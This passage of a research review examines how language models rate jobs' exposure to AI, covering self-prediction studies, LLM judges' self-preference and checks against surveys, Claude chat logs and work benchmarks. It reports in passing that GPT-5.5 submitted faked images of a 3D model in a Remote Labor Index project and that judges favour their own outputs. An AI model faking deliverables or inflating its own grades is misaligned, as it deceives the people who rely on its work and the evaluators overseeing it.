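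| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% (0.763) | 78.2% (0.753) |
| Llama3-70B | 82.8% (0.732) | 77.6% (0.747) |

Llama predicted its own results slightly less well than Qwen did. But the prediction accuracies are weak evidence, because Qwen gets 83.5% of the exam right and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as either model.

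AUROC is more informative because a predictor that always gave the same guess would score 0.5. The two self-predictions averaged 0.755, about 0.01 higher than the two cross-predictions, which averaged 0.743. When the predictors could also see the answer, the self-predictions averaged about 0.02 lower than the cross-predictions. Neither difference suggests that the models have inside knowledge of any practical value.

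Seeing Llama's answers helped Qwen, the stronger model, more than it helped Llama. Qwen's AUROC for judging those answers rose from 0.753 to 0.875, while Llama's rose only from 0.747 to 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, which lets it check Llama's work. A model rating job exposure has no answer to check, so it loses most of that benefit.

They also tested five smaller models without any training. Self-predictions had an average AUROC of 0.685 and cross-predictions 0.694, and Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.633 on its own results, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.844 on Mistral's.

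*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict, before responding, how another language model would score their response. Larger models did this well without help, especially those that reason step by step. Smaller models needed either training or a report card of their past results in the prompt. Training improved the smaller models' predictions by up to 52% on average across datasets, according to the paper's conference abstract.

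The report cards are encouraging, since Wang found that showing models their own scores did not stop them from attempting work they were weak at. Predicting a grade may be easier than acting on the prediction. However, a model can predict a judge's grade because the two share a view of good work, including any mistakes in that view. The same would be true of an exposure rater that predicted other raters' scores.

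### Asking about "you" or about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested most directly whether it matters that a question is about the model itself. They measured how 12 models behaved on nine evaluations covering capability, bias, lying under pressure and other conduct, then had the models predict the results, either for themselves or for "capable AI agents in general." The figures are correlations between predicted and measured rates, so 0 means the predictions did not help rank situations.

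| Information in the prompt | All nine, about itself | All nine, about AI in general | Capability, about itself | Capability, about AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Models' predictions were no less accurate overall when the question did not refer to the model itself. Their predictions about themselves also matched other models' behavior almost as well as their own, with average correlations of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behavior, an outside model with the same record predicted their behavior better than they did (0.28 against 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models asked about themselves describe AI assistants in general, probably from what they learned in training.

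On the capability evaluation, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. With so little model-specific variation to predict, the failure to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models can't have it. But on evaluations of whether agents follow policies, up to 97% of the variation was specific to one model, and the models still predicted their own behavior poorly.

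The 0.06 for capability is far below GPT-5's correlation of 0.69 in Park and colleagues' study, which may be a concern because exposure raters work from descriptions. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Park and colleagues' records came from about a thousand datasets of very different difficulty, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it is across the subjects of one exam. In addition, half of Blandfort and Pawar's 12 entries were small or mid-sized models.

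When they had only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher capability scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so these findings are more tentative than their others.

This evidence counts against the idea that trained disclaimers make models modest when asked about themselves. If the same pattern holds for job tasks, the Milan team's method would give higher ratings than the Eloundou rubric, though the ranking might hardly change.

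### Favoring one's own work

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of several, including its own, so favoritism could affect the grades. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this by having models compare news summaries. The models favored their own summaries, and those better at recognizing their own writing favored it more.

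However, a judge may prefer its own summary because that summary is better. Even when it prefers a worse one, it may be a poor judge of that question. To separate these explanations from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge voted for that answer just as often, its votes for its own answer reflected poor judgment rather than self-preference.

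Across repeats of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. The remaining bias varied by model. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, and 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Among the Qwen2.5 models on that test, the corrected bias rose with size, from slightly below zero at 3 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion, so stronger judges may not be fairer.

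*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, controls for answer quality more simply, by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. Exposure researchers could likewise compare a named system's rating of its own capabilities with the average rating outside judges give it.

Recognizable style also complicates the comparison. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed it by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing anything. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.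 The average self-preference was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores.

When the selections were labeled, all ten judges gave higher scores to one labeled "your own selection" than to one labeled "another language model," by about 0.4 points on average. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false, so the true source made almost no difference.

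Exposure raters have no work sample in front of them, so they can't favor a style they recognize or machine-written text in general. Chae and colleagues cite one explanation of self-preference that would produce the general preference, which is that judges like text they find predictable. But an exposure prompt can easily include a label naming the target system. The rater might give higher ratings if told that it is the target and lower ones if told that the target is another model.

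*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no clear evidence that models favor their own ideas when making forecasts. Five models proposed ideas for improving small machine learning systems and predicted how well each idea would work. After adjustment for each model's general optimism and the quality of the idea, models rated their own ideas 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. Forecasts of measured results may leave less room for favoritism than judgments of taste, and exposure ratings are supposed to be forecasts of that kind.

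A model might also favor other models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this with judges that never score their own output, and it cites earlier work that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate "the most powerful OpenAI large language model", so family preference could have affected its ratings even if it didn't interpret that phrase as referring to itself.

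### A crossed test on job tasks

None of these experiments had a model rate a job task, and none measured how much time a worker saved. They neither show nor rule out that a model's exposure ratings are higher or more accurate when it rates itself.

A direct test would have models from several companies rate the same few hundred O\*NET tasks once for each model in the group, including themselves, with the model being rated identified by name. The main difficulty would be that the models have different release dates. A model's training data ends before its release, so it may include a great deal about an older model and almost nothing about the model itself. If the model then rated the older one more accurately, the cause could be this difference in training data rather than an inability to judge itself.

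Researchers could reduce this problem by giving every target the same description and changing only whether the prompt calls it "you" or "another language model." Any difference in ratings would then come from the label, as in Chae and colleagues' experiment. This design would test for favoritism but not for inside information, because a rater that relied on the shared description would not need any other information about itself.

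Even a clear self-bonus would probably explain little of the disagreement among existing scores. Average exposure in Yin and colleagues' replication ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a gap more than seven times the bonus in the invented example. The bonus would matter more in a comparison between companies' models, where a few points could change which model seemed able to do more of a job. Researchers would have to test the models on the work itself to find out whether a higher score reflected greater ability.

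## Checking the ratings against use and against tests

Testing models on real work is slow and expensive, so most researchers have compared exposure ratings with existing human ratings, worker surveys, and records of what people ask chatbots to do. Some of this evidence is more independent of the rater than the rest. Human annotators have probably read the same articles about AI that the model trained on, whereas chat logs record what people used AI for, and graded work shows how well the AI did the task.

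Most of these checks test how the ratings rank tasks or jobs. A correlation stays the same if every rating rises by 0.1, so it can't show whether the ratings are too high overall.

### Ratings by people

The British index that Henseke and colleagues built from nine models correlates at about 0.75 with both the human and the GPT-4 versions of the Eloundou scores. If the nine models and GPT-4 shared an error that people don't make, and it accounted for 10% of the variance in both the index and GPT-4's scores, the index's correlation with GPT-4's scores would be about 0.10 higher than its correlation with the human scores, other things being equal. It is actually 0.005 lower.

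Any error that only language models make is therefore probably small. However, GPT-4's prompt was tuned, which weakens this evidence, and the comparison can't detect errors that people and language models share.

The index correlates negatively with older measures of automation, at −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's estimates and −0.47 with a measure of exposure to robots. So the nine models' ratings were not simply copies of older claims about which jobs would be automated.

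### Reports from workers

Henseke and colleagues also checked whether British workers in jobs with higher ratings were more likely to report using AI software. They compared workers in the same broad class of occupation and held age, education and other characteristics fixed. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the probability of reported AI use by 22.6 percentage points. They then added nine existing indices to the model in stages to see how much their own index still contributed.

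| Other indices in the model | Increase in reported AI use |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 points |
| Five indices of earlier technologies | 22.0 points |
| Those five and three generative AI indices based on human judgments | 16.0 points |
| All eight and GPT-4's version of the Eloundou scores | 15.4 points |

About two-thirds of the link remained, so the new index contains information about AI use that the older ones lack. GPT-4's scores added almost nothing to the human-based indices, which is further evidence against a large error that only models make.

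A public story about AI could inflate this link. Let a job's rating be *G* + *b*, where *G* is true exposure and *b* is the error the raters share. Let a worker's report be *A* + *e*, where *A* is actual use and *e* is the error in the report. The covariance between the two, which determines the strength of the link, is then

cov(rating, report) = cov(*G*, *A*) + cov(*G*, *e*) + cov(*b*, *A*) + cov(*b*, *e*)

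Only the first term is the relationship researchers want to measure. The last term is positive if the same story leads models to overrate a kind of work and leads people who do that work to call ordinary software "AI."

Suppose 30 out of 100 analysts and 30 out of 100 proofreaders use AI. Ten more analysts wrongly count their problem-solving software as AI because they have read that AI solves problems, and ten of the proofreaders who use AI don't realize that their grammar checker uses it. The survey shows 40 users among the analysts and 20 among the proofreaders. If the same claim about AI has also influenced the raters and they score analysis higher than proofreading, their ratings will seem to predict AI use even though actual use is the same in both jobs.

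The third term can also be positive. Employers may buy AI tools for analysts because of the same story, whether or not the tools save time. Even perfectly accurate reports of AI use would then match the ratings for the wrong reason.

Henseke and colleagues looked for signs of this in questions about other technology. The same step up in exposure raised reported use of information-sharing technology by 23.9 points and of decision-support software by 17.8, but had no significant effect on use of automated machinery. The link with decision-support software is hard to attribute to a story about AI, since that question didn't mention AI. But the questions concern different products, so the gap between 22.6 and 17.8 doesn't measure the story's effect. The information-sharing figure also suggests that the index partly identifies people who work with computers. When the researchers controlled for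 each worker's use of the other three technologies, the link with AI use fell to 14.9 points.

The ranking matched where AI use was growing. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, estimated use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and did not rise in the least exposed fifth. But the rating models came out between 2024 and 2026 and may have learned from text about that growth, so the match does not count as a successful forecast.

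### What people bring to Claude

Chat logs record AI use whether or not workers call it AI. Henseke and colleagues ranked their 44 work activities by share of conversations with Claude and compared that ranking with the exposure ratings. Within an occupation group, an activity one interquartile range higher in exposure was about half an interquartile range (0.511) higher in conversation share. The estimates from the nine raters ranged from 0.469 to 0.564, so the choice of model hardly affects this result.

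However, a language model also matched the conversations to the activities, and it may have made the same associations as the raters. When the researchers used a simpler method based on text similarity, the figure fell to 0.388, though the link remained significant for all nine raters. Either the first method inflated the link or the second matched conversations less accurately.

Anthropic reports in its labor market study that 97% of the tasks it had observed people doing with Claude fell into categories that the Eloundou scores rate as exposed, either directly or through added software. But those scores rate more than half of all tasks as exposed, so a high figure was likely anyway. The table compares Anthropic's breakdown of Claude use with the share of all tasks in each category, as reported by Mouchel and colleagues.

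| GPT-4's rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use | Use relative to share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed | 13.5% | 68% | 5.0 |
| Exposed through software or image processing | 41.4% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Unexposed | 45.1% | 3% | 0.07 |

On average, people used Claude about 75 times as much for a task that GPT-4 had rated directly exposed as for one it had rated unexposed. GPT-4 therefore seems to have missed little of what people later used Claude for, which is good evidence that it did not seriously understate exposure for tasks that people try.

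The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Yin and Ogut cite Bick and colleagues' finding that researchers matching chats to O\*NET tasks assign too many to generic ones. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to "Edit written materials or documents," although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list that task. Any rater would probably rate editing text as exposed, so these conversations would raise the rater's apparent accuracy.

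### Why low use doesn't show overstatement

In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-4 had rated 97% of the tasks people used Claude for as exposed. This figure doesn't account for tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed but Claude can't do, so a rater that called every task exposed would have scored 100%.

Those tasks would mostly show little or no use in the logs, as would tasks that Claude could do but nobody has given it. In computing and mathematical occupations, potential exposure is 94% according to the Eloundou scores, while Anthropic found enough use to count 33% of tasks as covered. The 61-point gap could come from overstated ratings, slow adoption, work done with other companies' models, or tasks too rare to pass Anthropic's threshold. Logs can reveal overstated ratings only where people have tried a task and the logs record whether the AI succeeded.

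People can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes, so observed use doesn't prove that a rater understated exposure by calling the task unexposed. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven models recent articles, and the models rated as unexposed 12% of the tasks for which AI use had been observed. Most of the tasks with observed use that were rated as unexposed in the team's final index involved some drafting or documentation, but the slowest part of the job was something else.

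The comparison is even less independent when it uses a popular measure called observed exposure. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), the same Anthropic report, counts a task toward this measure only if it has at least 100 recorded work uses and an Eloundou score of at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed therefore never counts as used, however often people bring it to Claude, so testing GPT-4's ratings against this measure cannot reveal any that are too low. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, rules out a score of this kind as independent evidence of adoption. The 97% figure doesn't have this problem, since it includes use of tasks that GPT-4 rated as unexposed.

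The rule also makes GPT-4 seem better at ranking tasks than it is. Across all tasks, its ratings separate those with observed use from those without at an AUROC of 0.766. Mouchel and colleagues found that the AUROC was 0.543, barely better than chance, among the tasks GPT-4 rated as exposed. Since these tasks have only two possible scores, an AUROC of 0.543 means those with observed use were about 9 percentage points more likely than the others to have the top score. The seven newer models reached 0.64 to 0.67 on the same tasks, so their ratings seem to better reflect which kinds of desk work people use AI for.

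That near-chance result is compatible with directly exposed tasks receiving 68% of use, because the AUROC gives a task with 100 uses the same weight as one with a million, and a few very popular tasks can account for most of the use.

### Whose work appears in the logs

Claude's users do different work from most people. According to Yin and Ogut, computing and mathematical jobs account for 52% of conversations in Claude's business channel, where they are even more overrepresented than among consumers. Across 22 groups of occupations, the ratio of a group's share of conversations to its share of employment varies 72-fold.

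The groups overrepresented in the logs tend to be the ones that exposure rubrics rate highly. A programmer is more likely than a cook to have a Claude account, so the logs include programming tasks but little menu planning, even if Claude could help with both. The ratings then agree with the logs partly because people in highly rated jobs are more likely to use Claude.

Comparing activities within an occupation, as Henseke and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this problem. Each activity's share of conversations comes from all of Claude's users together, so activities that programmers do often will rank high in every occupation.

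Yin and Ogut replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then ranked as the most exposed occupations, a group that had previously included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. The link between observed exposure and official projections of job growth shrank by 45%.

The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because the adjustment favors large occupations. Cashiers may rank high partly because there are so many of them. The adjustment also can't show what cashiers would ask Claude to do if more of them used it. Surveys that cover nonusers are better suited to that question, and their results differ considerably from the platform-based measures, none of which correlated above 0.41 with the share of workers in each occupation who said in a survey that they used AI at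 work.

### A simple rule that could pass these checks

Ranking jobs by the simple rule that AI does mental work would produce much the same order as the published scores. Rai compared the scores of 773 occupations with indices of the mental and manual ability each occupation requires.

| Exposure measure | Correlation with mental ability | Correlation with manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans index | 0.85 | −0.91 |
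| GPT-4's Eloundou scores | 0.70 | −0.83 |

Language models produce text, so an accurate exposure score should be higher for accountants than for roofers, and some correlation with mental ability is expected. But scoring jobs only by the mental ability they require would also predict which workers report using AI and which jobs appear in chat logs. A rater could therefore pass both checks without correctly identifying which of an accountant's tasks a model does well.

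Measures of exposure can agree because they both give physical tasks low scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that this explained much of the correlation between their index and the Eloundou scores. Among the remaining tasks, the two seemed to measure different things.

Comparisons within desk work are therefore more informative, and GPT-4's ratings do poorly there. Mouchel and colleagues report that the ratings separate physical from non-physical tasks with an AUROC of 0.815 but hardly predict AI use among the tasks GPT-4 rated as exposed. The simple rule would produce roughly the same result. The nine British raters do better, since their ratings predict AI use even among workers in the same broad class of occupation.

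The patent-based index avoids this problem because its correlation with mental ability is only 0.13, but that doesn't make it a better measure of exposure to language models. It is almost uncorrelated with the Eloundou scores (−0.03), and Rai notes that nobody has tested whether it measures what it should.

### Exams that models write

To test a model's capabilities directly, researchers give it a task and grade the result. Doing this for every task in O\*NET would take a lot of work, because there are almost 19,000 and someone has to write a realistic case for each. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, tried to avoid that work by having language models write and grade the tests.

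The study started with 2,058 core tasks from business and finance, management, and computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools each task required and judged whether a practical exam was feasible. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, could be tested with text alone and no tools. All three fields are among those with the highest exposure scores, so a text-only test leaves out most of the work that researchers most want to check.

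For each remaining task, a model wrote an exam with instructions, invented materials, an answer key and a program to score submissions. One exam asked the candidate to compute taxes and fill in a tax form. Thirteen models then took the exams. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% and were particularly weak at handling data and financial calculations. Models from 2024 averaged 40.5% and those from 2025 averaged 66%.

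Circularity returns at several points. The examining model selects the tasks it can test, which already involves assessing what language models can work with. If it lacks information about a difficult part of a tax preparer's job, the test will omit that part, and models with the same gap will score too high. If its answer key contains an error, a model that answers correctly loses points, and one that makes the same error gains them.

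Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler rejected exams whose answer key didn't score at least 99% under the scoring program. This removes exams whose key and program disagree, but the same model wrote both, so an exam can pass when they share an error. An accountant who checked a sample of the keys could find such errors. The exam scores also can't be converted into exposure ratings, because a worker who received a tax return that was 75% correct might save a lot of time or none.

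### Whole projects, judged by people

The Remote Labor Index avoids these problems by using work that people have already paid for. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

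Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The Decoder reports July 2026 scores of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Part of the rise came from the setup around the models. In the new runs, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but its rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

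The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI judges could replace the human ones. It calibrated the AI judges on older models' work, then used them to judge the new models. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold, which would put their estimates for both models at around 20%. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly.

The judges' mistakes show how a limitation they share with the agents can distort a test. To grade a 3D model, the judge has to open it in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work the agents do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model could have noticed. A correction based on older AI models also failed on newer ones, which is evidence against correcting exposure ratings once and reusing the correction.

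The 16.1% figure doesn't show that exposure ratings are too high. The AI had to complete each project alone, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Exposure requires only that a person working with the AI finish in half the time. A designer might do that by using the AI's floor plan and redoing its lighting, but the index would still count the project as a failure.

A high score wouldn't settle the question either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that projects like these are well defined and fairly self-contained. By contrast, an O\*NET task such as coordinating with suppliers often involves working out what the project is.

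### Workers grade answers to O\*NET tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), most of them at MIT, ran the broadest direct test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 models answer realistic cases based on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

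The answers reached that grade 60% of the time. They were at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time and better 27% of the time. At least 90% of the answers received a 4 or higher, meaning they were at least useful after edits. Since a worker can save time by editing a draft, the share of tasks with some saving could be well above 60%. But nobody timed the workers, so it is unclear how many tasks would pass the 50% threshold for exposure.

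These figures cover only the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, for which GPT-4 expected AI to save at least 10% of the time. The other 7,018 were not tested, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 underrated them. GPT-5 then wrote the test cases and checked that each one contained all the information needed to solve it. Workers confirmed that the cases were realistic, which is a better safeguard than relying on the model's own check, but in real cases workers often have to find the necessary information first.

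The short answers are another reason for caution. Models could write at most 700 words, but the workers said the computing cases would take a person 20 hours on average. Some graders may have accepted a good plan or summary in place of the finished work.

Success rates varied across occupations in a surprising way.

| Occupation group | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
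| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

A reader of exposure scores might expect nearly the opposite of this order. It doesn't contradict the scores, because GPT-4's screen excluded most repair work. The repair tasks that remained have a substantial written part, such as preparing a report, and may be easier than most legal writing. Lawyers may also grade more strictly than mechanics. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the simple rule that AI does mental work, because among tasks that involve text, AI doesn't seem more likely to succeed at those from more intellectual occupations.

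Success also depended only weakly on how long a task took. A task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 points lower. If that holds for real work, a rater that treats long tasks as beyond AI will rate many of them too low.

### The level depends on the test

Direct tests might seem to settle how high exposure ratings should be, but tests of models from the same year gave very different results.

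| Test | What counted | Result for leading 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole project at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% |
| GDPval | Experts rated the AI's version at least as good as a professional's | 39% (GPT-5) |
| Model-written exams | Median exam score | 65–79% |
| O\*NET cases graded by workers | Answer usable without edits, 1.5-hour task | Above 70% |

The gaps come from differences in the work chosen, the materials provided and the standard of success. The easiest tests put everything the model needs into a short prompt and ask for text, while the hardest involve many files and specialized software. A researcher could cite the first row to argue that exposure ratings are too high, or the last row to defend them.

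None of these four directly measures exposure, because none compares how long the same worker takes with and without the AI. The O\*NET cases come closest in their choice of tasks, but the Remote Labor Index and GDPval better match the conditions of real work.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare exposure self-ratings with measured performance task by task. The closest work either tests models on something other than the rated tasks or doesn't compare the results with ratings. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), for example, tests models with 263 text prompts that cover all 35 O\*NET skills, but a model's score on a skill such as negotiation doesn't show whether it rated a particular sales task correctly.

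Mertens and colleagues already have much of the data needed for such a comparison. They could use the published Eloundou labels for their 6,648 tasks to check whether workers accepted more of the answers to tasks with higher ratings. They could also have any of the 41 models that are still available rate the same tasks, then compare each model's ratings with its own results and with those of other models. This would cost little, because the expensive part was collecting more than 60,000 human grades, which is done. The comparison would mainly test the ranking of tasks, because the dataset has no measure of time saved and leaves out the tasks that GPT-4 screened out.

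A test of the level would need a sample from both sides of the rating. Researchers could draw 200 tasks that a model rated as exposed and 200 that it rated as unexposed, then time workers on real cases with and without the AI. Suppose 70% of the first group and 10% of the second turned out to be exposed. If the model had rated 55% of all tasks as exposed, the corrected share would be

0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.43

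The model would have overstated the exposed share by 12 points. With 200 tasks in each group, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points if each task had been timed often enough to classify it reliably. That would take several workers per task, with enough practice to use the AI well, and the result would apply only to the AI system they used.
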